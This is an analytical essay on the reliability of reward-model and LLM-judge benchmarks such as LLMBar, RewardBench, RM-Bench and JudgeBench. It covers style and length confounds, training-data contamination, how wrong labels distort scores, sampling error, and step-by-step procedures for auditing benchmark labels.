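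RewardBench may include a judge that gains on LLMBar by preferring plain answers. Lambert and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen1.5-Chat as reward models, and all three did better on the Chat-Hard section, which is mostly LLMBar, than on the ordinary chat pairs in the Chat section. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 70% on Chat-Hard and 57% on Chat. The top 20 models on the leaderboard all did better on Chat, usually by more than 25 points. A preference for plain answers would produce the Qwen pattern, because it would lose points on ordinary chat and gain them on LLMBar, but the scores alone can't rule out other explanations.

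A judge that favors less polished answers should do worse on LLMBar's natural subset, so that subset gives some protection against this bias. The overall LLMBar score makes the bias hard to see because three quarters of the items are adversarial.

Gains from correcting judges for length are also hard to interpret. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusted the scores of 33 reward models to remove the effect of length. Its best method raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about a point. The models may have become better judges. But if RewardBench's winning answers are often the shorter ones, as LLMBar's construction suggests for Chat-Hard, penalising length would raise scores even if judgement had not improved. Reporting the gain separately for pairs with longer and shorter winners would help to distinguish these explanations.

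### Same answers, different style

A different approach is to write each answer in several styles and see whether the verdict changes. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, did this for 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o rewrote the correct and the incorrect answer to each prompt in three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Every correct version can then face every incorrect version, which gives nine pairs:

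- In three "easy" pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In three "normal" pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In three "hard" pairs, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A judge that looks only at style and prefers elaborate answers scores 100% on the easy pairs, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. That averages to 50%, so style can't raise its overall score above chance. The gap between its easy and hard scores shows how much it relies on style.

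One of the examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. One incorrect answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and another makes the same mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 respectively, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

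Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest reward models of the time, scored 46.6% on the hard pairs and 70.1% overall. Judges have improved a lot since then, and Wang and colleagues reported an overall score of 86.2% in September 2025. That average doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hard pairs.

The control isn't perfect. Within the detailed and formatted styles, incorrect chat answers are about 16% longer on average than correct ones (406 tokens against 351 in plain text), so a judge that prefers shorter answers would probably gain a little. In mathematics, the lengths match to within 1%. In the safety items, the correct answer is a refusal when the request is harmful (284 items) and a real answer when the request only sounds harmful (157 items). Refusals tend to be short, so averages over all safety items could hide two strong length cues that point in opposite directions.

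Rewriting an answer can also make its label wrong. Liu and colleagues had people or programs check the original answers, but GPT-4o wrote the concise versions afterwards by summarizing them. If a summary leaves out the sentence with the mistake, the pair no longer has an incorrect answer.

### What happens when someone rewrites the items

RewardBench's mathematics items have a formatting cue that is much easier to see than length. In all 447 items, the correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". The formats differ because the correct solutions are reference solutions from a mathematics dataset, while a language model wrote the incorrect ones. A program that looked for the box would get every item right without reading the problems. These items make up half of the Reasoning score, since RewardBench weights mathematics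 and code equally.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A judge that relied only on format would have fallen to 0%, so the models were also doing some mathematics. If we assume that format decides some items and skill decides the rest, a 22-point drop means that format decided about 22% of the items. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the swapped formats were unfamiliar to the models.

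The format swap is one of 28 rewrites, none of which should change which answer is better. Some are mild, such as paraphrases, typing errors or ten quotation marks around every text. Others are adversarial, such as one that adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code. The table shows the effect on a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

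| Section of RewardBench | Original items | After all rewrites | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

These drops don't measure how much of the original score came from confounds, because a judge that reads every item properly can still make mistakes when it encounters typing errors or a misleading comment. The paraphrasing column is more relevant, since a paraphrase changes little besides the wording. Paraphrasing lowers scores by 5 to 12 points.

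The rewrites also changed rankings. Of seven leading reward models that score each answer separately, the best on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. Wu and colleagues then trained a second version of their own model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. It scored 1.7 to 5.7 points lower than the standard version across the four sections of the original items, but higher on the rewritten items in every section except Safety. When they used the two versions to choose chatbot answers or train on them, a judge preferred the second version's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Someone choosing between the two by RewardBench score would probably have picked the worse model.

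Most of these rewrites work better for testing judgments of general quality than of specific criteria. One prompt in *reWordBench* asks for two animals that live in the ocean. The winner is "Dolphin and shark." and the loser is a smoother sentence that names sharks, whales and dolphins. If a paraphrase dropped the whales, the loser would meet the request too. For a criterion like "use exactly 23 words", nearly every paraphrase would make the label invalid. Wu and colleagues paraphrased with a language model and checked only a small number by hand, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A benchmark that applied the method to narrow criteria would need to relabel the rewritten items.

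### Controlling for style and length

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid these cues. IF-RewardBench (Wen et al.) uses one model for all the answers to an instruction, which removes model-specific cues like the boxed answers and prevents a judge from scoring well by recognising the stronger model's style. Answer lengths can still differ, however. If an instruction asks for a closing list of sources, the answer that includes one will usually be longer than the answer that forgets it.

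In the final check, their annotators removed pairs with large differences in style, format or writing quality in either direction, but removed pairs with smaller differences only when those favoured the loser. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the writing is equally good in 40, slightly better in the winner in 30 and slightly better in the loser in 30. A judge that picks the better-written response, and guesses when the writing is equal, scores 50% on average. After the annotators remove the last 30 pairs, all of which this judge gets wrong, it scores 50 out of 70, or 71%.

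In practice, style probably gives away little about the gold label. None of the dedicated reward models that Wen and colleagues tested reached a Kendall's τ of 0.2, which corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. Reward models are sensitive to style, so they should have done better if style gave much away. Still, a safer rule would be to remove every pair in which the writing differs noticeably in either direction.

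Another option is to match lengths, as Lambert and colleagues did for one RewardBench subset by choosing two models whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters. But similar averages don't guarantee that length is balanced within pairs. If nine winners are each 20 words longer than their rivals and one loser is 300 words longer than its rival, the losers are longer on average, yet always picking the longer answer scores 90%. The winners in that subset also come from Llama 2 Chat 70B and the losers from Guanaco 13B, so a judge could still tell them apart by style.

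*JudgeSense* balances its preference pairs so that the longer answer wins exactly half of them. This required discarding 102 of the 232 usable pairs (44%), which left 130.

Balancing the pairs by length also nearly created a new confound. Only pairs with a longer winner were in surplus, so any rule for choosing which pairs to cut affected only that half. In an earlier version, annotators had been unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one half and 54% in the other. A judge that does better on clear cases than on close ones would have scored differently on the two halves, and the gap would have looked like a preference about length. The final version therefore has to account for annotator agreement as well. Balancing any further feature, such as formatting or tone, removes more pairs.

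*Judging the Judges* uses pairs in which the longer answer is not always the better one. Its original length items pair an answer with an expanded version of itself. A judge that simply prefers short answers could look unbiased on those items, so the revision adds 25 pairs in which one answer is a truncated copy of the other, with some of the content missing.

### Baselines that don't see the criterion

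The quickest way to find out whether a benchmark still contains cues to the gold label is to score judges that can't be following the criterion. The simplest is a rule that uses only the lengths of the answers. *JudgeSense* reports that picking the longer answer scores 48.2% on its relevance items and 50.8% on its preference items. Always picking the first answer scores exactly 50% on both, because every pair appears in both orders. Such rules take a few lines of code, but each one finds only the cue it was written for, so a length rule would not have found the boxed answers in RewardBench.

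A more general baseline is a classifier trained on the answers alone, without the prompt or the criterion. If it can predict the gold label on items it hasn't seen, the answers themselves contain cues to the label. The classifier needs a few hundred items to learn from, so on a benchmark the size of PrincipleBench it could only detect fairly strong cues.

The makers can also run a good judge twice, once with the criterion and once without. Suppose it scores 85% with the criterion and 75% without. Reading the criterion has closed 10 of the 25 points between the blind score and a perfect one, or 40%:

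(with − without) / (1 − without) = (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40

A judge can get a high blind score, without seeing the criterion, even if the benchmark has no confound. If the criterion is factual accuracy, a good judge will prefer the true answer without being told to, so its choice is very little evidence that it follows the criterion. The blind score shows how much of the benchmark result is such evidence. An ordinary reward model that takes no criterion can serve as the same kind of baseline.

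The strictest design pairs each item with a copy whose criterion makes the other answer win, as with the bread answers under "be concise" and "be thorough". Any judge that ignores the criterion then scores exactly 50%, whatever cue it uses. LLMBar's base-9 and base-10 sums work this way.

Many criteria have no natural opposite, though. For example, people rarely ask a chatbot for the answer with more factual errors. Zeng and colleagues built a small set of instructions that deliberately ask for unhelpful answers, but a judge may fail on them only because such requests are unusual.

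Reversing the criterion also doesn't catch a judge that treats "be thorough" as "pick the longer one" and "be concise" as "pick the shorter one", since it gets both copies right. Catching that judge takes items where length favors the wrong answer for the criterion, such as LLMBar's Catalonia question, whose long answer leaves out the referendum. A benchmark for thoroughness would need many such items, but they shouldn't outnumber the items where the longer answer is better, or "pick the shorter one" would be right more often than not.

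## What does it mean that LLMBar's items have appeared in training data?

A judge can pick up cues from length, style and position in an item it has never seen. It may also recognise an item because its training data included the prompt, the answers or the label. There have been many opportunities for LLMBar's items to enter training data, and some of their text was in training data before the benchmark existed.

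### Where the items came from and where they went

Zeng and colleagues took most of their instructions from five existing collections.

| Source | Who wrote its answers | Where LLMBar used it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | A version of LLaMA-7B | Natural |
| LLMEval² | People and models, in 15 preference datasets | Natural |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | Adversarial |
| OpenAssistant | People | Adversarial |
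| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Adversarial |

The last three are instruction-tuning datasets, which teach language models to follow instructions by pairing each instruction with an answer to imitate. In LLMBar's Neighbor subset, the losing answer is the dataset's answer to a similar instruction, so training on Alpaca has probably taught a model to give some of these losing answers as good replies to other instructions.

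LLMBar then released the finished pairs with their labels, and RewardBench later included them. RewardBench stores each item as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, the same format used to train reward models, so a developer who gathers public preference data in bulk could include it by accident. RABench reuses prompts from RewardBench with new answers and labels, so some LLMBar instructions may now be in a third benchmark.

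### What a judge can do with a leak

A leaked prompt helps a judge only a little. If the judge's training data included the question about a cube with sides of 4 and a good answer to it, the judge may more easily recognize that 96 is right. It still has to compare LLMBar's two answers, which were not in its training data.

A leaked answer can raise or lower a judge's score, depending on which answer leaked. Outside the Neighbor subset, some of the winning answers are the source dataset's own answers to the same instruction, so a judge that favours familiar text will tend to pick them. In Neighbor, the losing answer is the familiar one, so the same judge will do badly unless it has also memorised which question that answer belonged to.

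A judge that has learned the labels can recall which answer won without reading the answers carefully, so its score could approach 100% whatever its skill. The gain depends on how many labels leaked. If a judge would otherwise get 80% of items right, learning 36 of LLMBar's labels adds about seven correct verdicts, or 1.7 percentage points.

### An overlap that came through a synthetic dataset

In September 2024 Skywork AI released about 80,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on them took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, then found that the Skywork data and RewardBench shared prompts. His audit, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, used a program to search for runs of 7 to 13 words that appear in both a RewardBench prompt and a Skywork prompt. The program did not compare answers or labels.

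The program gives a match one point for each shared run. A single seven-word phrase scores 1, while an unbroken stretch of L words, with L at least 13, scores

(L − 6) + (L − 7) + … + (L − 12) = 7L − 63

The best match, a prompt that sets up a game like "20 Questions", scored 2,128. That corresponds to about 313 matching words in a row, which is too long to be a coincidence.

Lambert counted 673 matches, 36 of them with LLMBar prompts.

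| Part of RewardBench | Items | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 12 | 9% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 2 | 4% |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 5 | 11% |
| All of LLMBar | 419 | 36 | 9% |
| Mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| All of RewardBench | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

The 9% could be too high or too low. The published program searches six parts of the Skywork data separately and counts a prompt once for each part that contains a match, so the count of 36 may include repeats. Some matches may also be stock phrases. But the program can't find short prompts at all. It ignores one-letter words, so "Make up a nickname for me" has only five words to compare, which is too few to produce a match even if the Skywork data contains that instruction many times.

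Lambert traced the problem to a part of the data called Magpie Ultra, where he says he would never have expected it. Magpie is a method for getting a chat model to invent questions. The model receives only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and it continues by writing a plausible message. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions in Magpie Ultra this way.

According to Lambert, Meta probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, and Llama then reproduced them. Llama's training data and LLMBar could both include prompts from a dataset such as Alpaca, in which case the match doesn't show that anyone trained on LLMBar. Lambert adds that tracing the origin of each prompt needs more work. There is at least one simpler route, because the Skywork data also includes HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from ShareGPT, and some of LLMBar comes from ShareGPT too.

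### What happened when the matches were removed

Lambert released a copy of the dataset without the matching prompts and flagged the models known to have trained on the original. The Skywork team made its own cleaned version by removing matching pairs from Magpie Ultra only (*Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). This reduced the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. Liu and colleagues consider the remaining overlap scattered and probably harmless.

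They then retrained both of their reward models on the cleaned data.

| Reward model | Chat-Hard, original data | Chat-Hard, cleaned data | RewardBench average, original data | RewardBench average, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 87.3% | 88.4% | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| 27 billion parameters | 91.4% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% |

One model got about five more of the 456 Chat-Hard items right and the other about seven fewer, which could easily be chance. Most of these items come from LLMBar. Average scores rose slightly, which Liu and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that the overlap was real contamination, since contamination would normally have raised the original scores.

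That doubt is fair if contamination means leaked labels. Llama wrote new answers to the matching prompts, and another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them to decide which won. So the Skywork models could learn ArmoRM's preferences, but not which of LLMBar's answers was labeled better. ArmoRM's preferences might even have conflicted with LLMBar's labels, since the winning answers in LLMBar are often plain. Liu and colleagues similarly suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing the pairs.

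Results from another dataset suggest that prompt overlap matters little. Preference 700K, a widely used mixture of public data, matched 800 RewardBench prompts, more than the Skywork set did. Yet the same two base models scored only 67.3% and 71.7% on Chat-Hard after training on it, about 20 points below the versions trained on the Skywork set.

### Wrong labels as a trace

Land and Bikel found that a later Skywork model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed unusually often with wrong labels, which they took as a warning sign of contamination. Agreement with correct labels is much weaker evidence, because a skilled judge matches most of them anyway.

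Let b be the share of labels that a judge would match without having seen them, and m the share it has memorised. It then matches

m + (1 − m)b

If a judge has memorised 65% of the labels and would match 90% of the correct ones anyway, memorising raises its agreement with correct labels to 96.5%, which looks like ordinary progress. On wrong labels, where agreement without memorising might be 38%, it rises to 78%. Land and Bikel found 38% agreement with wrong labels for comparable models and 78% for the Skywork model, so if memorising were the whole explanation, the Skywork model would have learned about 65% of the wrong labels.

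A judge can also learn the mistake without ever seeing the item. Suppose the benchmark's annotators also labelled some of the judge's training data, and always marked a clarifying question as the worse answer. The judge would learn that habit and repeat their errors on the benchmark. Testing it on new items of the same kind would distinguish the habit from memorisation, because the habit would carry over to those items and memorised labels would not.

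Someone could run this check on LLMBar without querying any models, because the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page lists item-by-item verdicts from 118 systems as released, and Land and Bikel have published their suspect items. How clear the result would be depends on how many of LLMBar's labels are wrong. If 33 are wrong, a typical judge would match 12 or 13 of them and one like the Skywork model would match about 26, a gap too large to be chance. If only ten are wrong, they would match about four and eight, and roughly one of 118 typical systems would reach eight by chance.

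### Taking a quirk out of JudgeBench

In July 2025, Zhilin Wang, whose own reward models compete with Skywork's, tried another way to look for contamination without access to the training data. Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* responds to the second generation of Skywork models, which had beaten all others on seven benchmarks. Wang doubted that an 8-billion-parameter model that scores an answer in one step could rival reasoning models on JudgeBench, one of the seven.

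JudgeBench's knowledge subset has 154 items made from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends by asking for the chosen letter to be written five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition helps a program extract the answer but doesn't affect which answer is correct. Wang deleted the request from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which still contained the chosen letter once. A judge that had been assessing the content should have scored the same after this change.

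| Skywork reward model | Original items | Quirk removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 points |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 points |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 points |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 points |

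All five models lost points, perhaps because the repeated letters had made the final answer easier to spot. The first model lost far more than the others and fell behind the most closely related model, which had trained on 14 million fewer pairs. Wang attributes this to overfitting to the subset, but he calls the design imperfect and says that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gained from contamination.

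The caution is right because the first model lost only about a dozen more items than the others did, about 21 of the 154 compared with seven to nine each. Its extra training data may also have included many answers with endings of this kind, which could have taught it to rely on the format even if the data contained no JudgeBench items.

Wang also reports that the Llama version beat the Qwen version by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after training on the same data, which could mean that the benchmarks were already in Llama's own training data. But those gaps match a comparison of the Llama model trained on 40 million pairs with the Qwen model trained on 26 million. For the two models trained on equal data, the scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) give gaps of 10.2 and 6.6 points, and these smaller gaps still need an explanation.

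A March 2026 version of that paper addresses some of this, but its account of how the team removed benchmark data doesn't mention Wang's test. The team first dropped every training pair whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words and had a language model examine the new matches. Liu and colleagues report that none of these was real contamination. The paper now also tests the reward models by using them to train other models, which Wang had said was missing.

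The request for five letters contains 14 consecutive words that the matching program would count, so the 13-word filter, if it worked as described, removed every training prompt with that request in the same wording. It wouldn't have detected the repeated letters in the answers, because "KKKKK" is a single word.

LLMBar has no such quirk to delete, but its Neighbor items allow a similar test. Replacing an item's instruction with the one its losing answer was written for should make that answer win. A judge that recalled the old label would keep choosing the old winner, and that choice would stand out even more because the new winner usually also looks better.

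### Filters, new prompts and private tests

Filters based on shared words take little compute, and dataset makers can run them before release. They find copies but not paraphrases, and Wang notes that a language model can easily reword a prompt while keeping the question. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice item or writing "a." instead of "A)" may be enough to hide it from the filter. Requiring a shorter run of shared words catches more copies but also more coincidental matches. Even with a 13-word minimum, about 23% of the samples the Skywork team's filter flagged were false alarms. That minimum also misses prompts with fewer than 13 words, such as the cube question, which has 11 by the program's count.

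A flag on the leaderboard warns readers only about models whose training data someone has examined. Wang worries that this rewards developers for keeping their data secret. He proposes labelling every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, so that readers can see which results nobody outside the company can check. The label would not show whether a particular closed model had been trained on the benchmark's items.

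Benchmark makers can also write new items. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from people's unreleased conversations with chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations. RewardBench 2's 495-item Focus set borrows LLMBar's method of using answers to a slightly altered request as the worse responses. New items need their own checks, though, and Malik and colleagues checked the method behind the Focus set but not each item. LLMBar's makers examined all 419 of their pairs.

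New prompts also stop being new once they are published. RewardBench 2 has been public, labels included, since June 2025. The best score at launch was 77.2%, and within weeks the Skywork model with 40 million pairs reached 86.5%. The model may be better, so the rise isn't evidence of a leak. But a developer training a judge today can download the answers, so readers have to consider that any later score may reflect training on them.

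Private test sets avoid this problem, and Wang suggests them as a longer-term solution, but outsiders can't inspect their labels. Readers can dispute LLMBar's nickname item because Zeng and colleagues printed it, and Land and Bikel could flag suspect labels in RewardBench because they had the items. If 10% of a private benchmark's labels were wrong, its users might never find out. The makers could let an outside group audit the items under an agreement not to publish them, or replace the test each year and release the old one. Running a company's judge on a private test may also mean sending the prompts and answers to that company, though not the labels.

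### How judges' scores now compare with people's

In 2023, GPT-4 with its best prompt matched about 87% of LLMBar's labels, counting every item equally. Agreement between two people was 94%. Later scores are usually reported as part of Chat-Hard.

In October 2024 the larger Skywork model scored 91.4% on Chat-Hard, getting about 417 items right. Its LLMBar score was 91% if it got all 37 of Chat-Hard's MT-Bench items right, and 95% if it got half of them right. For the 2025 model with 40 million pairs, Liu and colleagues give only the RewardBench average, 97.8%. That average covers four sections, so the model must have scored at least 91.2% on Chat-Hard, even if it scored 100% on the other three.

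The best reward models therefore match LLMBar's labels about as often as two careful people match each other. This doesn't show that the models judge instruction following as well as people do, because the human figure measures agreement between people rather than with the labels, and the models' training may have suited this kind of item. The Skywork data includes OffsetBias, about 8,500 pairs in which the losing answer looks well made but contains a specific error. LLMBar's items are built in a similar way, so training on OffsetBias could raise a model's score even if no LLMBar items had leaked into the training data.

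RewardBench 2 helps separate recall from skill, because its prompts were new when the 2024 Skywork models came out. The larger Skywork model picked the right answer out of four on 93.2% of the Focus items, so it can spot an answer to the wrong question even when the prompt is unfamiliar. On PreciseIF, where the right answer is the one that obeys a stated constraint, it scored 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

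## How much do wrong labels change scores, and how can labels be audited?

A judge that scores 93% on LLMBar disagrees with about 29 of its 419 labels, and some of those labels may be wrong. If we know roughly how many labels are wrong, we can work out how far the score could be from the judge's true accuracy.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Take items with two answers. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, the share of items on which it picks the better answer, and let e be the share of items with a wrong label. The judge gets a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its measured accuracy is

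m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 6% of labels wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 85.2%, and one with 95% scores 89.6%. The better judge still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.4. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so someone who knows e can reverse the calculation. With e at 6%, a measured score of 88% means a true accuracy of (0.88 − 0.06) / 0.88, or about 93%.

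RewardBench 2 has four answers per item, so a judge that errs on a mislabeled item can pick any of three inferior answers and matches the wrong label only about a third of the time. Wrong labels therefore lower scores slightly more than they would with two answers per item.

The assumption of unrelated mistakes often fails, because related models share errors and judges trained on similar annotations can pick up the annotators' habits. Let s be the share of wrong labels that a judge matches. On the mislabeled items, the judge scores on a share s and is actually right on the remaining 1 − s. Its score and its accuracy are the same on all other items, so for two-way items

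m = a + e(2s − 1)

If 6% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge (s = 0) scores 94%. A judge that makes all the same errors as the labels and no others (s = 1) scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 94%.

Under this formula, a score can't differ from true accuracy by more than e, so a lead of more than 2e (12 points here) can't come from label errors alone. Label errors change the gap between two judges by 2e times the difference in their values of s. If the rates that Land and Bikel found for a Skywork model (78%) and its peers (38%) held on a two-way benchmark with 6% wrong labels, the Skywork model would score 4.8 points higher than an equally accurate peer.

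Very high scores can be a warning sign. If 6% of labels are wrong, a judge that scores 97% must agree with at least half of the wrong ones.

### Items that no judge can get right

Underdetermined items can also change a ranking. Suppose 10% of items are underdetermined. On the rest, 6% of labels are wrong and two judges have true accuracies of 95% and 90%, as before. The more accurate judge guesses on the underdetermined items and matches half of their labels. The other shares the annotators' preference for, say, fuller answers, and matches 90% of them.

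- The better judge scores 0.9 × 89.6 + 0.1 × 50 = 85.6%.
- The worse judge scores 0.9 × 85.2 + 0.1 × 90 = 85.7%.

The five-point lead is gone. A judge that is as accurate as the better one but answers "undetermined" whenever that is the right verdict scores lowest, at 80.6%, if the benchmark has no such label, because it gets no credit for those items.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, another set of items written in the same way would produce a somewhat different score. For a score m on n independent items, the standard error is √(m(1 − m)/n). At 85% accuracy, it is about 1.7 points for LLMBar's 419 items and 1.6 for PrincipleBench's 487. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 85% it runs from roughly 82% to 88%.

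Some published gaps are much smaller. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4 scores 85.2% and 85.4% on LLMBar with its two best prompts. Their averages weight the five subsets equally, although two have fewer than 50 items, which raises the standard error to about 2 points. Weighting every item equally changes the scores to 85.8% and 87.2%, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

Both prompts were scored on the same items, so only the items on which they differ contribute to the gap between their scores. The gap of 1.4 points is about six items. If the prompts differed on 40 items, a split of 23 to 17 would produce it, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time.

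RewardBench 2's first leaderboard has the same problem. Malik and colleagues list the top four models at 77.2%, 76.7%, 76.5% and 76.5%. The subset sizes and scores imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for the top model's average, so the gaps between the four are too small to rank them reliably.

Larger score gaps are more reliable. GPT-4 scores 77.2% on LLMBar with a plain prompt and 85.4% with the best one, a gap of nearly three standard errors. If 6% of the labels are wrong, they could explain the whole gap only if GPT-4 matched them 68 percentage points more often with the best prompt than with the plain one, which is hard to believe.

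Items that share a prompt aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. IF-RewardBench has 9,145 preferences but only 842 instructions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.4 points if every preference were independent, and 1.4 points if the judge got either all or none of the preferences for each instruction right. The real figure lies between the two. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) handles this by resampling whole prompts with all their answers 1,000 times and taking the interval from the spread of the results.

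Adding items to a benchmark reduces sampling error, but it doesn't lower the rate of label errors if the new labels come from the same process. A perfect judge would score 94% on a benchmark with 6% wrong labels, whether the benchmark had 400 items or 40,000.

### How to carry out an audit

An audit has to estimate how many labels are wrong, and then find out whether correcting them changes the ranking.

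1. Collect verdicts from a varied set of strong judges and set aside every item whose label most of them reject. Then draw a random sample from the remaining items.
2. Mix the two groups, hide the gold labels, and give the items to at least two readers who had no part in writing them. Each reader sees the prompt, the criterion and the answers in random order, and can choose an answer or "undetermined". A short reason helps later.
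3. Compare each reader's verdict with the gold label as well as with the other reader's verdict. Count label errors and underdetermined items separately.
4. Estimate both rates for the whole benchmark, with an interval.
5. Correct the wrong labels, take out the underdetermined items, rescore every judge and see whether the ranks change. Publish the old labels beside the new ones.

Mixing the groups matters because readers who know that an item is under suspicion will expect to find a fault in it.

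Suppose strong judges reject 40 of a benchmark's 419 labels, and the auditors relabel those 40 and a random 100 of the others.

| Group | Items | Relabeled | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by strong judges | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| All others | 379 | 100 | 3 | 11 |
| Whole benchmark | 419 | 140 | 31 | 39 |

The estimate is 39 wrong labels, or 9.4%. Finding three errors in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of 1% to 8.5%, so the total could be between about 32 and 60 (7.6% to 14%).

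Auditing only the disputed items gives misleading estimates of the benchmark's overall error rate. The 70% error rate among those items is far too high an estimate. Dividing the 28 errors by all 419 items gives 6.7%, which is too low because it leaves out every wrong label that the strong judges accepted.

Checking only flagged items can miss many errors. In Land and Bikel's audit, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the 874 flagged items as faulty (about 710), along with 3% of the 18,290 others (about 550). Roughly four in ten of the items it classified as faulty had therefore not been flagged.

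The gap may be much wider in HH-RLHF's test split, where Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, or 2.2% of the pairs. According to *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Gemini also judged the labels wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of flagged ones. If the 18.4% rate held for the whole split, about 1,570 labels would be wrong. That estimate depends heavily on Gemini's strictness. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, and any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. A majority of the three models confirmed 118 errors.

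Rescoring after correcting only the disputed labels favors the strong judges. Nearly every correction agrees with them, because their disagreement put the item on the list. Wrong labels that these judges share with the annotators go uncorrected and still count in the judges' favor. The disputed items can't be used to estimate s either, because selecting them by disagreement guarantees that strong judges match few of their labels. The random sample avoids this bias, but its three wrong labels are far too few for a reliable estimate. Settling a close ranking would take a much larger random sample or relabeling every item.

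### Audits of ordinary test sets

Tests with fixed answers have had more scrutiny. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions on which a perfect score should be possible. They ran several leading models on each question and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

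Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the audit removed 310 of 3,062 questions as flawed and corrected the answers to only 26. One removed question gives the number of stalls as both ten and twenty, then asks how many cows are in eight of them.

Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound, because an ambiguous question can go uncounted if every model reads it the way the answer key does. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the models' apparent mistakes. But cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real failures. For example, most of the models got a simple question wrong about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink.

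The kinds of fault vary with the benchmark. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), experts inspected 100 questions and rejected about 30. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and 28 had grading faults, where an automatic grader mishandled a response. A language model that saw the question, the official answer and several sample responses flagged invalid questions with 98% precision, although experts still reviewed its verdicts.

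Disagreement between models and the answer key can also be a poor guide to which labels are wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flags cybersecurity benchmark questions when at least half of the models choose the same answer and the key marks it wrong. GPT-5.4 checked the flagged questions against authoritative sources and found the official answer wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%). It was uncertain about most of the others. The paper doesn't extend the 23.8% to the full benchmarks because the flagged questions aren't a random sample.

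*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of AI alignment failures and audits the items used to test it. The researchers read 311 items from 24 benchmarks one by one. They attributed 79 to the detector's own errors, 89 to clear label defects and 46 to labels or scoring rules that were open to interpretation. Another 75 were at the edge of what the benchmark was meant to measure, and 22 remained unclassified. Of the 89 clear defects, 83 came from a single benchmark on prompt injection, so an average across benchmarks would have been misleading. The researchers had some interest in blaming the labels for their detector's misses, but they kept the official labels as the main ones and reported corrected labels beside them.

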